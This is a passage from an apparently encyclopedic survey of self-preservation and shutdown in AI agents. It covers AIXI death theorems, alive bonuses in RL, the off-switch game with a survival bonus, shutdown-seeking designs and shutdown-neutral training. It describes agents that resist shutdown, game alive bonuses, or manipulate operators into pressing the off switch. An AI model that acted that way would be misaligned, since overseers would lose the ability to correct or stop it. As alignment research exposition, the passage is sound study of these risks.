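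If the model does cover being off, the agent's response to shutdown depends on the preferences the designer gives it. If the designer gives "off" a probability of 0.001, a plan that leaves the agent off incurs a penalty of 6.9 for every step it stays off, and the agent should make some effort to prevent this. That would be built-in self-preservation, even if the designer only meant that the machine is normally running. If the machine is instead off for eight hours every night and the designer sets the probability to one third, the agent would have no reason to resist its usual shutdown, although it would still rate a permanent one as worse than its normal routine by 1.1 a step.

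An agent like those of Berseth and colleagues would learn the probability of being off from experience. If it has been on for 100 steps, being switched off is very surprising at first, but less so with every step. Suppose the model starts out as if it had seen "on" and "off" once each, and the agent's score includes the 900 steps after shutdown. The total surprise from being off is then about 324, or 0.36 a step. If staying on would bring more surprise than that, the agent would score better switched off, which is an extreme case of the dark-room problem.

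A curious agent with no preferences chooses the plan from which it expects to learn the most. If its model covers being switched off, it will predict that it would learn nothing in that state, so it should avoid being switched off. This would be instrumental self-preservation, since the agent would stay on only in order to learn.

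## How reward decides whether an agent avoids death

A surprise minimiser had a reason to keep running if its score at each step was positive, but not if it was negative. The same holds for any agent that adds up rewards until it dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for a very general kind of learner in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. People who train simulated robots have run into the same effect, often by accident.

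### When the probabilities do not add up to one

The learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight toward the environments that predicted it. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this calculation, so AIXI is useful only for proving things.

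Some of the programs stop making predictions partway through. AIXI can't leave them out, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep producing output. Its probabilities for the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1, and the name for an assignment of probabilities with this defect is a *semimeasure*. For example, a semimeasure might give probability 0.6 to the observation "fed" and 0.3 to "hungry", and nothing to anything else, which leaves a shortfall of 0.1. In symbols, the shortfall after a history h and an action a is

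L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the semimeasure and the sum runs over every possible observation e, including the reward that comes with it.

Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI's policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in an observation. If no observation comes, the policy can't choose an action and the agent never acts again, which is a simulated death in the sense used so far.

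A more familiar way to represent death is as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent if the reward in that state is 0 (their Theorem 5). Starting from any environment μ with a shortfall, they construct a second environment μ′ in which the missing probability, 0.1 in the example, becomes the probability of entering the death state. Every policy π then has the same expected total reward, V, in both:

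V(π, μ) = V(π, μ′)

The death state adds terms to the sum, but each is multiplied by a reward of 0, so the total doesn't change. An agent can therefore act as though death were worth 0 even if its designers could find no representation of death in it.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Martin and colleagues first considered an agent that already knows its true environment, to separate the effect of reward from the difficulty of learning. If an action brings certain death (L(h, a) = 1), its value is 0. When rewards are never negative, the agent will not choose that action if another has a positive value (Theorem 7). When all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so the agent will choose death whenever it can (Theorem 8).

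With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step makes an endless life worth 10, as it did for the creature on the grid. A reward of −1 makes it worth −10, so death, at 0, is better. The only difference is that the designer has subtracted 2 from the reward for being alive. This is surprising, because subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences alone. It does so only when every policy collects the same number of rewards, and an agent that dies collects fewer. If the designer represents death as an explicit state and subtracts 2 there as well, the preference for living comes back:

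| Reward scheme | Each step alive | Each step dead | Value of life | Value of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 subtracted while alive | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 subtracted throughout | −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 |

In the first and last rows, life is worth 10 more than death. Whether an agent avoids death depends on how the rewards for living compare with the reward in death. When a shortfall represents death, that reward stays at zero even if the designer shifts all the others. Martin and colleagues conclude that a designer can use the range of rewards to set a universal agent's self-preservation drive. Death is the worst outcome for the agent if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0.

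Most real reward schemes mix positive and negative rewards, which the theorems do not cover. Suppose an agent expects a reward of −1 for three steps and then 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would choose to live, because its life is worth −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same life is worth −1.5, so it would choose to die. An agent that discounts future rewards heavily can therefore prefer death even when most of its life would be good.

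### Surviving as evidence of safety

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience. That experience is biased, because it can never include the agent's own death. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses that are identical except that it is perfectly safe under one and has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step under the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. The agent gives that hypothesis a probability of about 11 per cent after 20 steps and about half of one per cent after 50. By then, its estimate of the risk of dying at the next step has fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, even if the true risk is 10 per cent.

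Martin and colleagues proved a general version. They showed that an agent's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a version with the risk removed (Theorem 10). AIXI's estimated probability of death along the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk (Theorem 11). No agent would live long enough to reach that limit in an environment with a constant 10 per cent risk, so the result matters there for what it implies about an agent that has been lucky so far.

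The agent's reasoning is still reasonable. If a thousand agents started in each kind of world, all of those in the safe world would be alive after 50 steps, but only about five in the risky one would be. A survivor that thinks it is probably in the safe world is therefore usually right. But the five survivors in the risky world would be just as confident, and nothing they could observe while alive would correct them.

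An agent that avoids danger doesn't become overconfident in this way. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same observations, and their relative weights never change. AIXI becomes certain that it will never die, but not that it is unable to die. It would have to take risks and survive to become sure of that.

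### Death or ignorance?

The shortfall may have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a program, which serves as a hypothesis about the world, may stop making predictions even though the world carries on. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so he is partly revisiting his own idea.

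Wyeth and Hutter came to the question by trying to give AIXI goals other than reward. Once an agent can value any history of actions and observations, its designer has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. If breaking off means death, the designer can assign it a value directly, which need not be 0. If it reflects the agent's ignorance of what comes next, the semimeasure, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The agent then needs a rule for choosing among them. Wyeth and Hutter study the *Choquet integral*, which for bounded values like these amounts to assuming the worst distribution in the set.

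When the smallest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. They disagree in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. An agent there chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 gives the interaction a one in two chance of ending before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending is death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses 1. If ending reflects only the agent's ignorance of what follows, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, the smallest in this environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of choosing 2, but they don't give a figure. Always choosing 2 works out to be worth 4/3, so the agent chooses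 2 instead.

Theorem 8 also fails under the changed reading. Suppose every reward is −1 or 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the death reading, an action after which no program predicts anything is worth 0. An agent that is pessimistic about the unknown would instead expect a reward of −1 at every step from then on, for a total discounted value of −10. No life could be worse than that, so the agent would have no reason to seek its own death.

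Wyeth and Hutter also found a technical advantage for the pessimistic rule. Under fairly general conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible for the death reading once rewards can be negative. They caution that treating the shortfall as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they call their analysis exploratory. The 2016 theorems are still correct as mathematics, but they describe agents for which the end of prediction really is worth 0. This is easy to arrange in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the program that runs the simulation decides when an episode ends.

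### Homeostatic rewards that death cuts short

The proof that Keramati and Gutkin's agent keeps its body steady does not hold for an agent that dies while away from its setpoint. The calculations here, which come from neither paper, apply the zero for death to homeostatic rewards to show what happens in that case.

Suppose first that the agent pays a penalty at each step equal to its drive. If it lives on with drives D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, its future is worth

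−(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

A drive is never negative, so this sum is never above 0. Death stops the losses and has a value of 0. Living can match that only if the body stays exactly at its setpoint forever, which is impossible for a body that uses up its reserves. An agent with this reward should therefore choose the first quick death available, even if food is two steps away.

Now suppose that the reward is the *fall* in drive. An agent starts at D₀ and dies after t steps at drive D. Collecting terms as in the earlier proof gives

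total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵗ⁻²Dₜ₋₁) − γᵗ⁻¹D

If the agent had stayed at D forever instead of dying, the bracket would have continued with the terms γᵗ⁻¹D + γᵗD + γᵗ⁺¹D + …. These add up to γᵗ⁻¹D/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) leaves γᵗ⁻¹D, the same as the last term above. So the agent is indifferent between dying at D and living on at D forever, because each further step at a constant drive gives a reward of 0, as death does.

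More generally, the value of living on from a drive of D is D minus a weighted average of all the agent's future drives. The agent therefore prefers to live if it expects its drive to be lower on average than it is now. A hungry creature that can see food prefers to live. A creature at its setpoint can't improve its state, so death is at least as good as any other option. Suppose such a creature would alternately get hungry and eat, so that its future drives would be 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With γ at 0.9, this healthy life is worth −0.53, so the creature should accept an instant death just after a meal, though not just before one.

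This reward discourages slow deaths, such as starvation, but not sudden ones. Hunger raises the drive before it kills, and the creature loses points as the drive rises. A creature whose drive goes from 0 to 10 in ten steps loses about 6.5 points along the way, compared with 0.53 if it eats regularly.

A designer can fix this by treating death as a jump to a very high drive. The table compares three reward schemes for a creature with a drive of 4.

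| What happens next | Penalty equal to drive | Fall in drive | Fall in drive, with death counted as a drive of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recovers to 2, then stays at 0 | −2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| It stays at 4 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| It worsens to 6 and stays there | −60 | −2 | −2 |
| It dies at once | 0 | 0 | −16 |

In the last column, the creature has a reason to avoid every kind of death, and the designer sets how strong that reason is by choosing the number, here 20. This built-in self-preservation would apply equally to a death that an operator intended.

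The nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues did not need a fix for this problem. Its four-legged animals died only when a nutrient store left its limits, which put the squared distance from the setpoint at 1 or more. They began each episode with a squared distance of no more than about 0.06. At 100 points per unit, an animal lost at least 94 points, before discounting, by the time it died. Death also ended the penalties for tilting and using force, but these were tiny by comparison. An animal that could also die by falling off a cliff would have lost far fewer points if it fell with its stores nearly full.

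### Paying robots to stay upright

*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) criticized almost all earlier studies of survival in artificial agents for using hand-crafted rewards, which do not guarantee that the agent will try to survive. Such rewards can also need a lot of trial and error, as in simulated walking. In most walking tasks, a fall ends the episode. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, explains that this discourages falling because the character gets no reward for the time left in the episode. It also keeps early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

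After a fall, a Q-learner multiplies its estimate of the next state's value by 0. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), programs should not do this when an episode reaches its time limit, usually 1,000 steps, because the robot hasn't fallen. Keeping the estimate at the time limit improved training significantly, especially for the two simulated bodies that reached the limit most often.

Getting zero reward after a fall deters an agent only if staying up would earn it more than zero. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates this with an upside-down pendulum that a controller has to balance. Without early endings, the controller can get stuck letting the pendulum hang down. Ending the episode when the pendulum tips too far prevents this, but if every step brings a negative reward, the controller then throws the pendulum over as fast as possible to end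 the episode. This can be remedied with a penalty for ending the episode or an *alive bonus*, a constant reward for each step before a fall. A third remedy is to exponentiate the negative rewards, which turns small ones into values near 1 and large ones into values near 0. This requires no tuning of a bonus, but it slowed learning in the pendulum test. According to the paper, earlier work had not sufficiently emphasized the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings.

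Alive bonuses can also reward an agent for standing still when it is meant to learn to walk. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a popular humanoid task that gave 5 points for every step without a fall. A humanoid that stood still for 1,000 steps earned 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort, and could gain a little more by falling forward at the end. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, but these scores are weak evidence that a humanoid can walk. The paper's search method kept finding policies that stood still, so its developers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. They also raised the threshold to 6,000, which their method reached after about 142,600 episodes on average.

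*Learning to Locomote* tested the size of the bonus on a two-legged walker, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per time step. To compare the trained walkers fairly, the researchers scored them without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 scored much higher than the others. The one trained with no bonus tended to fall forward, and the one trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step.

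A rough model shows how a large bonus can trap a learner. Suppose a beginner earns 1 extra point a step by walking but has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling at each step, while standing is perfectly safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are:

| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking badly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 134 |
| 5 | 500 | 401 |

Whatever the bonus, a learner that can walk without falling earns more by walking than by standing. But at a bonus of 5, a learner that has already discovered standing loses points by practising walking, so it may never learn to walk without falling. The model does not explain the failure with no bonus, where the difficulty was discovering a gait at all.

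It is also possible that a bonus is not always necessary. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) removed it during training from three walking tasks in a different simulator. Two learning methods, including the one used in *Learning to Locomote*, still learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but neither succeeded when episodes continued after a fall. In those tasks, the early ending seems to have helped mainly by keeping the learner away from hopeless positions. *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of humanoid movement, still uses a constant survival bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

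### A survival drive that nobody chose

An agent can also get a bonus for surviving from a reward formula designed for another purpose. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability, D, that an expert took each of the agent's steps. The agent gets a higher reward for looking more like the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that the usual formulas for this reward each give either only positive or only negative values.

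One reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it rewards the agent for every extra step, whether or not the step resembles anything the expert did. To show how strong this effect is, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5, which made the reward the same for every step. A simulated one-legged hopper trained on this constant reward, without demonstrations, still reached about a third of the expert's score. It did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The hopping task mostly rewards staying up, so an agent rewarded only for surviving could appear to have learned by imitation.

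The same formula does harm on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. In one worked example, an expert goes from a first place to a second and then to the goal. A learner goes to the second place, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's whole route. The discriminator gives almost no reward for the step back. The first move makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, so D is 1/2 there. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. In base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these two moves are about 0.30 and 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent gets more reward by delaying the finish.

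Kostrikov and colleagues then had people in virtual-reality headsets demonstrate two tasks for a simulated robot arm, reaching a block and pushing it next to another one. Even with 600 demonstrations, an agent trained on the positive formula completely failed to imitate them.

The other common formula, log(D), is always negative, so it pushes agents to finish early. This suits tasks where the agent should reach a goal quickly but ruins tasks where it should stay up. A third formula can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that negative rewards can also give a false impression of successful imitation. In some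 simple tasks, an agent learned to reach the goal without any demonstrations because doing so ended the penalties. The paper notes that tasks where an episode can also end in failure are more complicated, since failure ends the penalties too.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* solves this by learning the value of an ending instead of assuming it is 0. The program adds a marked state after each ending, and the discriminator learns that state's reward by comparing the agent's endings with the expert's. If that reward is rₑ, an ending contributes γrₑ/(1 − γ) to the value of the last step. An agent that ends an episode where the expert would have carried on now gets a poor reward for everything that follows. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. In the terms of the 2016 theorems, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced an implicit death reward of 0 with an explicit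 one learned from the demonstrations.

The hopper's drive to keep going was a form of self-preservation that had been built in unintentionally. The researchers could detect it because the simulation had a separate score and a known expert for comparison. Someone who saw only that the hopper stayed upright would have thought it had learned this from the demonstrations.

### Could a wish to die make an agent safer?

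Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect deliberately, as a *tripwire* that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerous. Existing tripwire proposals need a designer to specify a condition the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. They call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design challenge.

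Timing the agent's death looks like the hardest part. The pendulum controller needed very little skill to end its episode, as did the Doom agents that learned to end theirs early. If dying is that easy, the agent will die before it does any useful work. If the designers make dying difficult, the agent has a reason to acquire the abilities it needs to die, which could include breaking into the computers that run it or alarming its operators until they shut it down. The tripwire was supposed to catch those abilities. An agent that learns as AIXI does would also treat each failed attempt as evidence that the method does not work, and would try another.

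## The off-switch game with a survival bonus added

The simulated walkers avoided falling because they were rewarded, sometimes by accident, for staying up. An agent without such a reward may still protect itself, because it can achieve most goals only while it exists. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the view that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The paper quotes a short version of the argument by Stuart Russell, one of its authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

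The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, that switching it off makes success less likely, and that it can affect whether it is switched off. These assumptions can fail. For example, if a robot's only goal is for the coffee to arrive, switching it off doesn't make success less likely when another robot will fetch the coffee.

The argument also assumes that nothing else the agent values outweighs the benefit of staying on. In a widely used version from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with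 it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make "a wide range of goals" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. Each state has a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them to the states.

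Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards for these states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Over an endless run, its average reward depends only on where it settles, so it settles in the state with reward 4. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 18 put the 4 on a state other than shutdown, so three-quarters of the assignments favour staying on.

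Turner and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the ways to reassign its rewards among states, provided the agent can settle in at least one other state. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for a small example with three alternatives. They suggest that in Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for perhaps only one reward function in a million. Shutdown can have any reward here, unlike death for AIXI, which was always worth 0.

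They also define the *power* of a state as roughly the average reward the agent could go on to get from there, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of shutdown is 1/2. The power of a state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. Actions that lead to more power are usually more likely to be optimal, but in one of their counterexamples, such an action was optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

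The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward and don't discount the future. Turner and colleagues add that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real agents often can't observe their whole situation, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random.

Thorstad objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are three places to settle outside it, about 97 per cent of the reward assignments send the agent to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But that reply rules out letting the reward of every state vary freely, which the original count depends on.

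He also doubts that the reassignments are much evidence of how an agent is likely to turn out. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never likely to end up with it.

Krakovna and Kramar tried to connect the counting to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the states it visits during training but leaves the rewards of all other states open. For any reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there are then others that swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. If these reward functions are all equally likely and there are many such states, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting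 the shutdown problem*, replies that trained systems don't treat each new situation as unrelated to the old ones, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Thorstad seems right that these counts are not probabilities, but a trained agent might still resist being switched off. It might carry over from training either a respect for people's requests or a habit of finishing what it has started. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against the larger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. A robot could avoid the off switch until the coffee is ready without seeking that much power.

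### Letting the person decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, the robot is considering an action that has a value U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for U, which the person knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as Nature drawing U at random and showing it only to the person.

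Let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 2 more than acting at once and 6 more than switching off, which is worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about U, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it.

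The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain about U. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 expects 10 whether it acts or waits, and any doubt about the person's judgment makes acting better. The advantage also requires the person's decision to depend on U. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of switching the robot off regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

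Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever value U has. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8e, so the robot should act without asking if the person is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also worked out the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

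Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U increases, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring becomes less attractive if the robot is confident (σ is small) or if the person often overrules it for no good reason (C is large compared with S).

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful. The model covers only a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn U might have less reason to leave the decision to the person.

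### Adding the bonus

The robot in this game has no survival drive. The calculation below, which is not from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adds a bonus, b, that the robot receives if it is still on after the decision. It assumes that the person always judges U correctly and ignores the bonus.

Acting at once is now worth 4 + b. Deferring is worth 0.6 × (10 + b), because the robot gets the bonus only when the person lets it continue. Switching itself off is still worth 0.

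| Bonus b | Act | Defer | Switch itself off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −8 | −1.2 | 0 | Switch itself off |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Defer |
| 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 0 | Defer |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Act or defer |
| 8 | 12 | 10.8 | 0 | Act |

The robot stops deferring once b exceeds 5. This is also the amount of harm that the bad action would do, and the match is no coincidence. Acting and deferring give different results only when the person presses the switch. In those cases, acting brings U + b and deferring brings 0, so in general

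value of deferring − value of acting = P(press) × (−E[U | press] − b)

The robot therefore prefers deferring to acting when

b < −E[U | press]

The robot defers only if the survival bonus is smaller than the average harm that the person prevents by pressing the switch. This means the robot would still favour being switched off after learning that the person had decided to do it.

The robot would stop deferring at b = 5 even if the probability of the bad outcome were 1 per cent instead of 40, although its choice would then matter less to its expected payoff. The size of the benefit, 10, doesn't affect this threshold either. A robot with a bonus of 2 would defer about an action that might do 5 units of harm but not about one that might do only 1, so it could accept correction on serious matters and still resist it on small ones.

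The same condition applies when the person makes mistakes, but the limit is lower because the person sometimes stops good actions. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, U averages about −2.9 when they press, so the robot stops deferring at a bonus of about 2.9 instead of 5. At an error rate of 25 per cent the limit is 0, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

These limits apply to the total value of staying on, which could be much larger than the reward for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of just 0.05 per step over an endless run is worth 5. The bonus also doesn't have to come from a reward for surviving. It could be the value of some other goal that the robot can pursue only while it is on, such as collecting stones that the person doesn't care about. The condition therefore covers both built-in and instrumental self-preservation. If the person did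 care about the stones, their value would be part of U, and the person would take it into account before pressing the switch. (Some researchers claim that agents with bounded needs are easier to interrupt, which in this model would mean a smaller b.)

A designer could compensate the robot for being switched off. Suppose b is 8 and the robot receives a reward c whenever the person presses the switch. The robot prefers deferring to acting if c is more than 3. But if c is more than 18, it does better switched off even when its action is good, so it has a reason to get the person to press the switch. The range between 3 and 18 is wide, but a designer who doesn't know b or U could easily miss it.

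### Agents built to seek shutdown

In the first row of the table, a bonus of −12 makes the robot switch itself off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a similar design, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could implement it with reinforcement learning and that it would avoid some of the dangers of instrumental self-preservation. It would also serve as a tripwire, like the negative-reward agents that Martin and colleagues suggested, because its shutdown would alert developers to a dangerous capability.

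To get useful work from such a system, people would have to make shutdown depend on the work. The best-known objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the system would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might also misbehave on purpose, since people tend to switch off machines that do harm.

Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the system and the discount factor is 0.9. If its operators are certain to shut it down after a task that takes ten steps, doing the task is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Alarming them into shutting it down after two steps would be worth 0.81. Without discounting, the system would have no reason to hurry, but it would still cause alarm if that made shutdown even slightly more likely.

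Goldstein and Robinson believe that their proposal can overcome the problem of manipulation. Any system whose goal depends on what people do has some reason to manipulate them, which is one possible defence of the proposal. But a system that needs people's approval can fail by frightening them, while for a shutdown-seeking system, frightening people may be the quickest way to succeed. The proposal looks safest if the operators shut the system down promptly at the first sign of trouble, since a small provocation is then enough. If they hesitate, the system has a reason to do something worse.

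Selection might also work against the design, because people who copy or modify such systems may keep the versions that stay on. Similarly, owners in the earlier example could end up with evasive agents that their tests had missed.

### No preference about length of life

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a stricter requirement. The agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

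In his model, an agent can leave a button alone, make it more likely that someone presses it, or make it less likely. The agent's preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and it prefers a higher chance of getting what it likes better. It cares about interfering with the button only because of the results. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterward.

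Only an agent with no preference between being shut down and continuing to run will leave the button alone. Even if a designer balances the two outcomes exactly, a small change can break an ordinary tie. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a life of five steps in which it collects two stones and a life of ten steps in which it collects three. One more stone in the longer life would give the agent a reason to prevent shutdown.

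Thornley's solution is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life. A POST agent prefers four stones in ten steps to three stones in ten steps. It has no preference between either of these and two stones in five steps, and adding stones to one option doesn't create one. A survival bonus that depends only on how long the agent stays on would also leave a POST agent's preferences unchanged, because all lives of the same length would get the same bonus.

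In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) developed a reward function called DReST to train agents this way. It penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Suppose an agent plays four rounds. Its reward in each round is the share it collects of the coins available in a life of the length it chose, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier choice of that length. If it collects every available coin, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 by always choosing the long life, and 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8 by choosing each length twice. An agent that can't remember earlier rounds can spread its choices only by choosing at random.

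Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents controlled by deep neural networks, and to language models. In their gridworlds (small grids of squares), an agent collects coins and can move onto a button that postpones the end of its life. They measure two things. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

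With two possible lengths of life, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer life 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged over lengths and weighted by how often it chooses each. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and collects all the available coins in short lives but only half in long ones, has a usefulness of 0.75.

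The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. According to an online summary of the paper, also called *Towards shutdownable agents* and updated on 7 October 2026, they were also more useful than ordinary agents in gridworlds they had not seen in training. The advantage was 11 per cent with one standard learning method (PPO) and 17 per cent with another (A2C). These percentages use the special measure of usefulness, which doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short life with few coins.

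These results do not yet show that an agent will leave its off switch alone. In a gridworld with two possible trajectory lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still postpones its own shutdown half the time. Thornley's proposal also relies on the claim that an agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Choosing at random when neither option requires a sacrifice is some evidence for this, but a better test would make the agent give something up to use the button that delays shutdown.

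Thorstad (2026) criticises both the theorem and the remedy. He points out that Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down. An urgent request would change what the agent believes, because the person making it probably knows of some danger. He compares this with his dog, who prefers to eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. This reasoning is largely the same as in the off-switch game and has the same limit. A robot with a survival bonus of 8 could learn from the request that its action would do 5 units of harm and still have a reason to continue.

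Thorstad criticizes the remedy on the grounds that neutrality wastes opportunities. He describes a gridworld where a life lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and puts a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent does this only half the time, so it averages 1.5 coins if it collects one in each short life. Both agents score 1 for usefulness, because each collects all it can in the time it has. Thorstad calls the half-coin difference a *safety tax* and says that putting more coins within reach of the longer life can make the tax as large as one likes.

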